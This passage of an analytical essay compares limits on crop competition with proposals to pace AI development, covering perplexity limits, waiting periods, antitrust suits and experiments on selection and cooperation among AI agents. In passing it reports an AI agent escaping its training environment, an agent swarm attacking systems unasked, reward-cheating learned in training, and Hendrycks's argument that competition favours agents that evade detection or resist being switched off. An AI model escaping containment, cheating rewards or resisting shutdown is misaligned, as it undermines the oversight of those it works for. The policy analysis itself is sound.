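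The regulator may also have misdiagnosed the problem. Li argues in *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China's Domestic Demand Problem* that China's deeper problem is weak demand at home rather than too much production. If so, some factories that now look surplus would be useful once households had more to spend, and closing them would be a mistake.

### Frank's case for a tax

Frank wants the government to interfere with "the lightest possible touch", so he generally prefers taxing positional competition to banning it. His main proposal would replace the American income tax with a steeply progressive tax on what households spend. A household would report its income, then subtract its savings and a standard deduction, such as $30,000 for a family of four. If that family earned $100,000 and saved $20,000, it would pay tax on $50,000.

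The rates would start low and rise steeply. For a household that already spent $4 million a year, the rate on further spending might reach 100%, so a $2 million extension to a mansion would cost $4 million. Frank expects the rich to build smaller extensions and be no less happy with them, because beyond some point their happiness depends on how a mansion compares with others. The government wouldn't have to decide which houses or parties were excessive.

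Frank says this would create new wealth "out of thin air", and the formula from the four-plant example gives the same result. If the four plants are firms, their competitiveness settles at 0.75 without a tax. At a competitiveness of 0.2, each firm would gain 2.75 per unit of extra competitiveness, so a tax of 2.75 per unit removes the incentive to compete harder.

| Situation | Competitiveness | Output of the firm | Tax | What the firm keeps |
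|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax, all four firms | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Tax, all four firms | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Tax, one firm competes harder than the other three | 0.60 | 1.40 | 1.65 | −0.25 |

Each firm keeps exactly as much with the tax as without it, and the government collects 2.2 from the four. All of that money comes from output that the firms had been wasting on competition.

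The model also suggests why firms might prefer a limit to a tax. If a rule held all four firms at 0.2 without taxing them, each would keep 0.80 instead of 0.25. Firms that ask for limits on their own rivalry may therefore be describing real waste while asking for the remedy most profitable to them.

The calculation assumes that the government can measure competitiveness. Frank's tax avoids that problem by covering all household spending, but it would not directly apply to what firms spend on competing with one another. To tax that spending, a government would have to target something specific, such as advertising, and would again have to separate the useful part from the wasteful part.

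Frank's best precedent is pollution. He says that taxing it achieved the desired cuts at an eighth of what direct regulation would have cost, and he cites the American permits for sulphur dioxide. But inspectors can measure sulphur dioxide as it leaves a chimney, and the gas does not benefit anyone, whereas advertising sometimes gives people information they want.

Besides taxes, Frank's remedies include direct rules, such as the helmet rule and the limits that many American communities set on the size of signs. Both work because the competitive trait is easy to see and the limit is easy to check, just as a tall plant is easy to spot in a short field.

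### Shermer's defence of order from below

Shermer draws the opposite lesson from Darwin. He thinks economies organise themselves without a government, just as living things evolved without a designer, though they look designed. In his analogy, a firm corresponds to a species, and firms that serve customers badly die out. Of the 100 largest American companies on a 1917 list, 61 no longer existed by 1987. Kodak once had 96% of its market. The government sued it twice over its dominance, but digital photography ruined it.

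These examples are a good answer to the fear that a large firm will dominate forever, but a weaker one to Frank, whose argument explicitly assumes that markets are competitive. A forest stays tall even as its old trees die, because the saplings that fill the gaps compete with one another for height.

Shermer also disputes the antler example, quoting the scientist Jared Diamond. A female can judge a male's quality by his antlers because they are a burden. She could learn nothing from a tuft of red hair, since any feeble male could grow one. Some business spending may work in the same way, for instance when an expensive advertising campaign suggests that a firm expects its customers to come back. Wheat stems have no such use, because a farmer can judge a plant by its grain. Limiting costly signals among firms could therefore destroy information, a loss that doesn't occur when breeders shorten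 wheat.

Diamond also calls analogy "dangerous guidance" and says that we have to judge regulation without reference to peacocks. This is right, and it also applies to arguments from wheat and to Shermer's reliance on natural selection to make markets look trustworthy.

Shermer's more serious objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that decentralised decisions use more of it than any planner could gather. Breeders avoid this problem because the weight of the grain reflects the effects of things they don't know. Regulators can't avoid it, so the objection is much stronger against them than it would have been against Borlaug or Jennings.

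The history of crops counts against a general trust in order that arises without central planning, since wheat became more competitive in early farmers' mixed fields. But natural selection also produced the basic machinery of photosynthesis, which breeders have rarely managed to improve. If markets are similar, a regulator should expect waste where rivals take from one another, and should be slow to interfere with how firms make things.

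Intervention also has drawbacks. Shermer argues that agencies are expensive, prone to favouritism and almost impossible to close. He cites the economist Donald Boudreaux, who expects that equalising incomes would make people compete harder for other kinds of status, such as political power, athletic success and good looks. A height limit for plants carries the same risk, because it could shift competition to roots or side shoots.

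### Why firms are harder to control

A breeder owns every plant, discards most of them, and owes the rejected ones nothing. Firms have owners with legal rights, along with workers and creditors who lose when a firm closes, so no regulator could discard most of them as a breeder does.

Breeders also change the plants, while a regulator changes only the conditions under which firms compete. The firms remain unrelated rivals, and each can still gain by breaking the rule, so the regulator must keep enforcing it. A polysilicon executive told Cai that the industry association had held several meetings and recorded what was agreed, but that some companies ignored the agreements because nobody could penalise them.

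Frank expects rich households to rush to extend their mansions if the government announces his tax in advance. He welcomes this as a way to stimulate a weak economy, but a firm that knew a limit was coming could also spend heavily before it took effect.

Firms, unlike crops, can also take their rivalry elsewhere. *Beijing warns automakers against overseas price wars* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 Chinese regulators warned the country's carmakers not to start price wars in foreign markets.

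Firms can also try to change the rule or the people who make it. Frank thinks the main problem with monopolies today is that they buy favours from the government. It is also hard to get a limit adopted at all. In 2015, after promoting his proposed tax for about three decades, Frank thought the United States was at most "a hair's breadth" closer to adopting it.

### Whose interests the outsider serves

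Breeders had their own interests, but their aims mostly matched those of farmers, who wanted more grain from each field. Farmers who were disappointed by a new variety could often go back to the old one the next season. But breeders' measurements left out traits that mattered to some farmers, such as how well a rice variety suppressed weeds.

A government has many more aims, and they conflict. It may want cheap goods for consumers, profits and jobs for its industries, and friendly relations with trading partners. Low-priced solar panels serve the first aim and harm the others.

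Governments can also compete. Now TV's *Market Regulator Says Involution Abroad Is Hurting the Image of Chinese Manufacturing* (2026) describes an article in which Luo Wen, the head of China's market regulator, blames local governments for part of the country's price wars. Luo wrote that some of them compete over policies, subsidies and resources, and use public investment funds as disguised subsidies. Local lenders prop up failing firms, and companies expand without regard to demand. Subsidizing local firms in this way is like feeding the tall plants in one part of a field.

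The national regulator is better placed to stop this, because it answers for the whole country rather than one city's factories. But to people abroad it looks like another competitor, because it has its own country's exporters to protect. A regulator can serve the common good of only the people it answers to, and an industry's customers and rivals may live elsewhere.

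## Limits on competition among AI developers

In the second half of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began asking for limits on their own industry. In July, 1,134 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI exceeds human ability.

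Nobody in this debate seems to have argued from plant breeding. Amodei cites banking as his precedent for outside supervision. The five premises still apply to AI developers as they do to other firms.

### Useful and wasteful parts of the race

Suppose every developer cuts three weeks from its safety testing. Each releases its next model three weeks sooner, so none gains on the others, just as no plant gains on its neighbors when they all grow longer stems. The only benefit is that customers get each model slightly earlier, and all the models are less well tested. If every developer instead makes its models more capable, customers get better models, which is closer to Denison's example of a more efficient enzyme.

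Duplicated training runs are harder to classify. Several companies spend heavily on training models that do much the same things, and one model could in principle serve all their customers. But a single supplier could charge what it liked, and any flaw in its model would affect everyone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but these are the usual benefits of competition, and limiting competition could reduce all of them.

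Developers can also compete to be safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few did, he writes, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. He gives no figures. He acknowledges that commercial pressure also pushes standards down, that this "race to the top" works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

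OpenAI's experience in September supports the premise that no rival can easily stop alone. After an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI would have lost much less ground if every developer had paused for the same time. Still, OpenAI did pause, and Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead, so an AI company can evidently exercise some restraint on its own.

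The most serious harm from the race among AI developers may fall on people outside it. In wheat, by contrast, long stems harm the competing plants and their farmer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers would bear only part of such a loss, so even if they could all agree on a common pace, they might choose one that was too fast for everyone else.

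People who want to slow AI development mainly hope to avoid a collapse, and any money saved on training would be incidental. The closest parallel in crops is lodging, in which plants fall over because their stems bend or break or their roots give way.

### Perplexity as the trait to limit

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model does this, with lower values meaning better predictions. A model's perplexity is 2 if it typically gives the correct next word fragment a probability of one half, and 4 if it typically gives it one quarter. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

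Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity to compare developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the various methods for building AI systems mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He suggests common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. Altman and Brockman took up the idea a week later and called perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

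Small changes in loss can matter a great deal. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, and that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct fragment had risen only from 37% to 47%. A limit would have to be quite precise, and OpenAI has not said where the first one should be.

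Developers would also need a common test. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure perplexity on their own unpublished code, so their figures are not comparable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a common test.

Perplexity, like crop height, is fairly easy to measure. But breeders shortened stems to get more grain, whereas a perplexity limit would hold back the product itself, because a model that predicts text better is usually more useful to the people who pay for it. Since better prediction isn't waste, the case for a limit has to be that models are improving faster than people can learn to control them, so some of the improvement is worth delaying.

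Computing power is the main alternative to perplexity as a basis for limits. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the argument that perplexity is better because much of the recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently. Figures from Anthropic support this. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models advanced the state of the art, and a limit of 10^26 calculations per training run would not have stopped them.

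### How developers could get around the limit

Larsen and colleagues show that a developer could make a strong model look weak. In their example, a model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to any text fragment containing a Z. An auditor would notice this trick, but a developer could also change how the model splits text into fragments, train it to predict something other than the next fragment, or add data that worsens its score. Some of these changes have legitimate uses, so it may be unclear whether a developer is cheating.

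Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes Pachocki's proposal but finds three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, which 凤凰网 sets out in a Chinese report on the reply, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One is that developers could worsen the score with almost no effort and without weakening the model. A breeder who measures wheat does not have this problem, because the plants cannot change the ruler's reading.

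A perplexity limit would also miss everything a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems and rewards good results. Kaplan compares several OpenAI models using Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

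Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a limit would not affect. The study covers 19 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. All are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Ivanov predicted each model's score on a general capability index from its release date and its perplexity after pretraining. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress did not depend on lower perplexity (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

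If the same is true of the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would move money and researchers to the later stages. The effect could be larger if reinforcement learning eventually needs better pretrained models. Larsen and colleagues are unsure whether it will, and think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to be trained into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build still more capable systems.

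A limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, much as a height limit for crops could shift competition to other traits. Kaplan's remaining objection is that reinforcement learning may be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaces. If a model can get the reward by cheating, it may learn to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the artificial settings in which models practise tasks, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

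Besides loss, Kaplan would therefore track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This comes closer to judging whole plots, because if the limit also covers the finished model, a developer gains less by moving effort from one stage to another. But nobody has a way to combine these measures that is as simple as weighing a plot's grain.

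Developers can also stockpile progress under a limit, because they would have every reason to keep looking for better training methods that they were not yet allowed to use. If the limit later rose, or one company broke it, models could improve very quickly, and anyone who stole the methods could use them at once. Short wheat does not store up unused height in this way. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI has this problem, and they would also restrict research on training methods. Even without that restriction, they favour a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a delay is useful even if some of the lost progress is later regained.

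### A waiting period between models

Amodei's plan would also limit how soon a new model can help build the next one. He fears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster than people can follow. His November essay outlines a five-part law: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development.

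As a first step, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

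This limit resembles a shorter stem more closely than the perplexity limit does. Customers can benefit from a new model during the wait, while its developer temporarily gives up one way of getting further ahead. The limit also doesn't require measuring intelligence, although someone has to decide which models advance the state of the art and what counts as capabilities research.

A 14-day wait may be too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's promise to slowing down to 85. As an optimistic case, he supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra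 year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

By this arithmetic, the legally required wait that Amodei wants might meet his aim, but the voluntary wait falls far short. He calls the voluntary wait an experiment and a small step. The gap between the two also follows from the second premise, since a company acting alone loses ground every day it waits. Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Other news could have moved it too, but investors do not seem to have expected the 14-day wait to cost the company much.

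### Who would set the limit

Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits among themselves and society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Their essay does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is too harsh on the principle, since OpenAI does propose that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. But it is a fair description of the current proposal, which cannot stop any developer because it neither quantifies the thresholds nor names anyone to judge compliance.

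The employees' letter is the closest parallel in AI to the ice hockey players' vote for helmets, because people who work for rival companies asked for rules that would bind all the companies. It is weaker evidence than a secret ballot of everyone affected, because only those who agreed signed, and employees do not decide what their companies do. But many of the signers could lose money if their employer slows down, so self-interest probably does not explain their request.

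An agreement among companies may also be illegal. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders formed an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace. Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and he had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for an exemption.

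Public statements of support are much weaker evidence of a cartel than the Chinese polysilicon makers' plan to buy up and idle factories. Still, the subscribers have a real complaint, because paying customers lose something when suppliers agree to improve a service more slowly. Competition law has no simple way to weigh that loss against a lower risk of disaster. If each company adopted the same perplexity limit on its own, as Pachocki suggests, a court might still have to decide whether they had in effect agreed to it. A law would avoid most of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government and would not need a deal with its rivals.

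Amodei therefore wants legislation that would give the government power to block risky training. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that people outside Anthropic received the plan coolly. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company is asking for rules that will protect it from competitors.

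That charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Risk assessments and audits cost a small company more, relative to its revenue, than a large one. Firms can also profit from a limit on their own rivalry, as the example of four firms under a tax or a rule showed. But a limit on the most capable models would be a poor way to protect the leaders' position, because it would restrict them first and give everyone behind them time to catch up. How far the charge holds depends on details such as whether smaller developers are exempt. A company that stands to gain from rules can also be right about the danger, so the charge is a stronger reason to have someone else write the rules than to have no rules.

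It is unclear whether the United States will pass such a law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects its chances to improve when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but notes that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. The law would need a majority in Congress and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

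### When a weak rule makes things worse

A rule can also do harm if it applies to the wrong companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both can spend money to make the system safer and to improve its performance, and they share the revenue. A regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

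In the model, a weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rule at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a rule the developer would contribute 4 units of safety and the specialist 2, for a total of 6. The regulator then requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 5. The developer can cut its contribution to 1, knowing that the specialist must supply the other 4 to sell the product legally. The total falls from 6 to 5.

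A stronger standard that applies to both companies can have the opposite effect. Each might be willing to spend more on safety if it could rely on the other to do the same, but neither can make a promise the other has reason to believe. The law makes both promises credible. In the model, safety and performance can then both be higher than without a rule, and both companies can be better off.

The model concerns companies at different stages of making one product, so it does not show what happens among rival developers. Its warning applies most directly to proposals to regulate the uses of AI but not its developers. The 2026 plans avoid that mistake because they target developers. The result for strong rules also gives a reason a company might sincerely ask for regulation. It may want to be more careful but be unable to rely on others to do their part.

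### Developers outside the limit

Developers not bound by a limit on competition could take what the others give up, as weeds can in a field of short wheat. They include companies in countries that have not adopted the limit, such as the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

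Ivanov's figures give a rough idea of how quickly outsiders could gain on the leaders. The overall frontier has been improving by 16.6 points a year and open-weight models by 13.3, so the leaders have been pulling away by about 3 points a year. If a perplexity limit cut the leaders' progress to 52% of its former speed, or 8.6 points a year, open-weight developers who ignored the limit would gain on them by nearly 5 points a year. The outsiders might slow down too if much of their progress comes from copying the leaders, but they would speed up if they stole training methods that the leaders had developed and could not use.

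Amodei proposes seeking agreement with China on safety while keeping American export controls. The controls are meant to keep democratic countries far enough ahead that they can take time to be cautious. Relying on scarce chips may have a weakness, judging by McCandlish's figures, because a shortage matters less when an advanced model requires less computing power. Small training runs are also easier to hide.

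Verification looks feasible inside the companies that accept a limit. Amodei's September plan calls for outside evaluators to work in each company with access like that of employees, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. They would check whether the company kept its commitments and report incidents. They could also detect manipulated perplexity scores. Larsen and colleagues say this would require auditors to read the training methods and data, and perhaps to train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.

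Foreign developers are harder to check, because evaluators can work inside a company only if it or its government lets them in. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help both sides respond to an accident, but it does not let either confirm how the other trains its models. Amodei acknowledges in his plan for global coordination that verifying compliance would be difficult.

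Open-weight models are the easiest to measure, but they are also the hardest to control because a developer cannot take back a copy that someone has downloaded. Ivanov tested the perplexity of 19 of them without working for any of their developers, and the results were similar on web text, code and other material. An inspector could do the same on the day a model came out, but by then anyone could have downloaded it. A limit on open-weight models would therefore have to apply before release, which again requires access to the developer.

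## Selecting AI systems that compete less

A developer has more power over its own models than a regulator has over firms. Like a breeder, it can change them and decide which versions to copy, release or drop, so it could try to select for restraint. But developers compete for customers, and may have to keep the versions that sell best.

### Natural selection or breeding

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will favour selfish AI systems. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI development meets these conditions because companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy the designs that succeed.

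Hendrycks expects many of the successful designs to be harmful. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options. They will tend to earn more, and other companies will feel pressure to copy them. An agent that a business cannot easily switch off will also outlast one that is easy to replace. Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish because it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything.

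People still choose which models to build and release, but Hendrycks thinks this makes little difference. A company under pressure from rivals selects the models that keep it competitive, even if its staff would prefer others.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion that AI systems will therefore become selfish. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, yet many breeds are gentle because breeders killed, or chose not to breed, dogs that attacked people. They argue that selection tends to produce selfishness when nobody looks ahead and chooses which individuals reproduce. AI engineers do look ahead, and they also make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from rival companies, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring.

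Boudry and Friederich judge whether a system is domesticated by who controls its reproduction. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power, they would have "gone feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. They add that a domesticated system may not be safe either, because some breeders want fighting dogs and an army may want lethal machines.

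*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* equates these with domestication and going feral. Müller and colleagues are much more worried than Boudry and, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under complete, centralised human control.

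The history of wheat shows that control over reproduction is not enough by itself to reduce competition. Early farmers controlled which plants reproduced, since they harvested the seed and sowed it again, yet their wheat became a stronger competitor than its wild ancestors. They could have selected plants that competed less, but they mixed their seed and never compared uniform plots.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether market competition could push developers towards dangerous AI systems that none of them wants. They point to aviation, where flying has become much safer despite hard competition between airlines, because of better engineering, regulation and passengers' concern for safety. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

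Aviation is a good precedent for faults that hurt the customer, but a weaker one for competitive traits, because an agent's restraint mostly benefits people other than its user. A customer may be very satisfied with an agent that outbids or misleads everyone else.

### What one simulated market selected

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what a market selects when its agents cannot plan for it. Each market had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same multiplication and subtraction problem with five-digit numbers.

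Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, they were also fined 500 for a wrong answer. In another, they paid 1 unit for each token (a fragment of text) they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. For comparison, they ran populations without payments, in which they replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

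| Version | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Under the charge per token, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. One that used 160 tokens lost 60 units a round and could last 17 rounds. Agents saved tokens by leaving out intermediate steps, and one of the surviving prompts began "You are a silent calculator". Skipping these steps made their answers worse, but the market paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones.

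The agents had no memory, and the researchers never told them how the market paid, so they could not have been scheming. This supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can produce harmful behaviour without intent. But the experiment also fits Boudry and Friederich's definition of domestication, because the researchers controlled all the copying. The payment rule caused the problem. A plant breeder would make a similar mistake by selecting for ever shorter stems without weighing the grain.

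Customers who checked the sums would have stopped buying, and Pilgrim and colleagues accept that agents that do poor work are less likely to succeed where people check it. The danger is greater for work that customers cannot or do not check.

### Copies of one model as a pure stand

A group of AI agents that are all copies of one model with the same instructions resembles a pure stand, while a group of agents from rival firms resembles a mixture. In Biernaskie's formula, competitiveness settles at 1 − R, where R is relatedness. Four agents from unrelated models would therefore end up with a quarter of the output they could have had, like four unrelated plants. If the four were two copies each of two models, R would be 0.5 and they would end up with half.

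The developer has to keep or drop a model according to how well its copies do together. As with wheat, the copies do not have to recognise one another. Ordinary product testing may not show how well they do together. Software companies often try a new version on a small share of users first, so the new agent mostly meets old ones, like a tall plant in a short field. As in the four-plant example, the new version can look like a great improvement even if everyone would be worse off once it replaced all the old ones. To detect the loss, the company would have to compare groups that all use the new version with groups that all use the old one.

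The comparison with a pure stand fails when copies work for different people. Two identical wheat plants fill grain for the same farmer, but two copies of a model may represent two people bidding for the same house. Each person wants to win and can instruct their copy accordingly. Montazeaud and colleagues pointed out that plants in a field need to be alike only in the genes that affect competition. An AI agent's instructions also affect how it competes, so copies of one model with different instructions can compete as unrelated plants do.

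Developers could build some restraint into the model that users' instructions could not remove. Users who wanted a tougher agent might then go to another developer, just as short wheat loses out to taller plants that get into the field. Relying on one model would also expose every user to the same flaws, much as a disease can spread through a uniform crop.

Hendrycks also warns that AI systems have much more in common with one another than with people, so any tendency to favour relatives would lead them to cooperate among themselves and not with us. Selection among groups has a similar drawback, because it can produce groups whose members treat one another well and outsiders badly.

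### Scoring agents singly and as a group

*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the way researchers score agents changes what evolves. The agents were small neural networks, not language models, and they learned by trial and error. They played two computer games in groups of five, drawn from a population of 50.

In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so picking too quickly destroys the orchard. In both games, each player gains by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others.

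Some agents also had a "reward network", which gave them extra reward depending on how well they and the other players were doing. This network worked as an inherited motive. The agents learned how to play over many games, while the reward networks evolved more slowly, as successful networks replaced unsuccessful ones.

Groups without reward networks earned about 0 in total in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest, which is what they would get by picking every apple as fast as possible. Giving each agent its own reward network, scored by how many apples that agent collected, tended to produce selfish networks. It did not help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest when partners were random.

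Two changes produced much better results. In one, the researchers grouped cooperative agents with other cooperative agents. In the other, they gave all five players in a game the same reward network and scored it on the group's total return. The shared network worked even with random partners, and it did about as well as a motive that researchers had designed by hand. It gave the five players identical motives, like plants in a pure stand, but each player still had its own way of playing, which the researchers scored on that player's own return.

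The shared network combined identical motives with a group score, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The results from grouping similar agents suggest that relatedness can be enough without a group score, because the researchers still scored each of those networks on one agent's return. But the researchers could directly measure how cooperative each agent had been, for instance by how long it spent cleaning, and the reward networks had perfect information about the other players' rewards. Agents from rival firms would rarely have either kind of information.

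Language-model agents do not cooperate reliably without help. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that every modern model tested defected throughout in ordinary social dilemmas, which are games like the prisoner's dilemma. Various additions to the rules could sustain cooperation, some far better than others. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better depended partly on which model had written them.

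A year later, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported a larger experiment in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. The experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, which are among their companies' smaller models. The models wrote 9,216 strategies for three games, half under instructions to serve the group and half under instructions to serve themselves.

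The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with an agent that used one of these strategies. After every few games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and type of instruction. Copying was more likely if the other user had earned more, but even the largest possible gap raised the chance only to 73%. The researchers ran the simulation for 2,000 generations and repeated it 100 times for each game and group size.

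In the public goods game, contributions double in value and the whole group shares them equally. In the collective risk game, at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common pool game, players draw on a stock that regrows unless they take too much. The table gives the final results, with welfare scaled from 0% (the worst possible total for the group) to 100% (the best).

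| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with group-serving instructions, groups of 4 | Users with group-serving instructions, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Large groups did much worse in every game. One reason is that, as with plants, each member of a larger group bears less of the harm it does by competing. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back 0.50 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

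Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection also helped the small groups. If half of all users have group-serving instructions, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of such users. Those groups do well, so others copy their members. A group of 64 would almost never consist entirely of such users by chance. Montazeaud and colleagues' simulated fields had the same problem when each field started from too many different seeds.

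The experiment also shows that groups whose strategies all come from the same model do not always cooperate. GPT-5.4 Mini's groups came close to the worst possible result in the public goods game when most of their strategies followed selfish instructions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's groups did well in that game even when every instruction was selfish. But in the common pool game, 64 of its strategies reached only 50% of the possible welfare, even though all were instructed to serve the group. A developer could run this kind of test before releasing a model.

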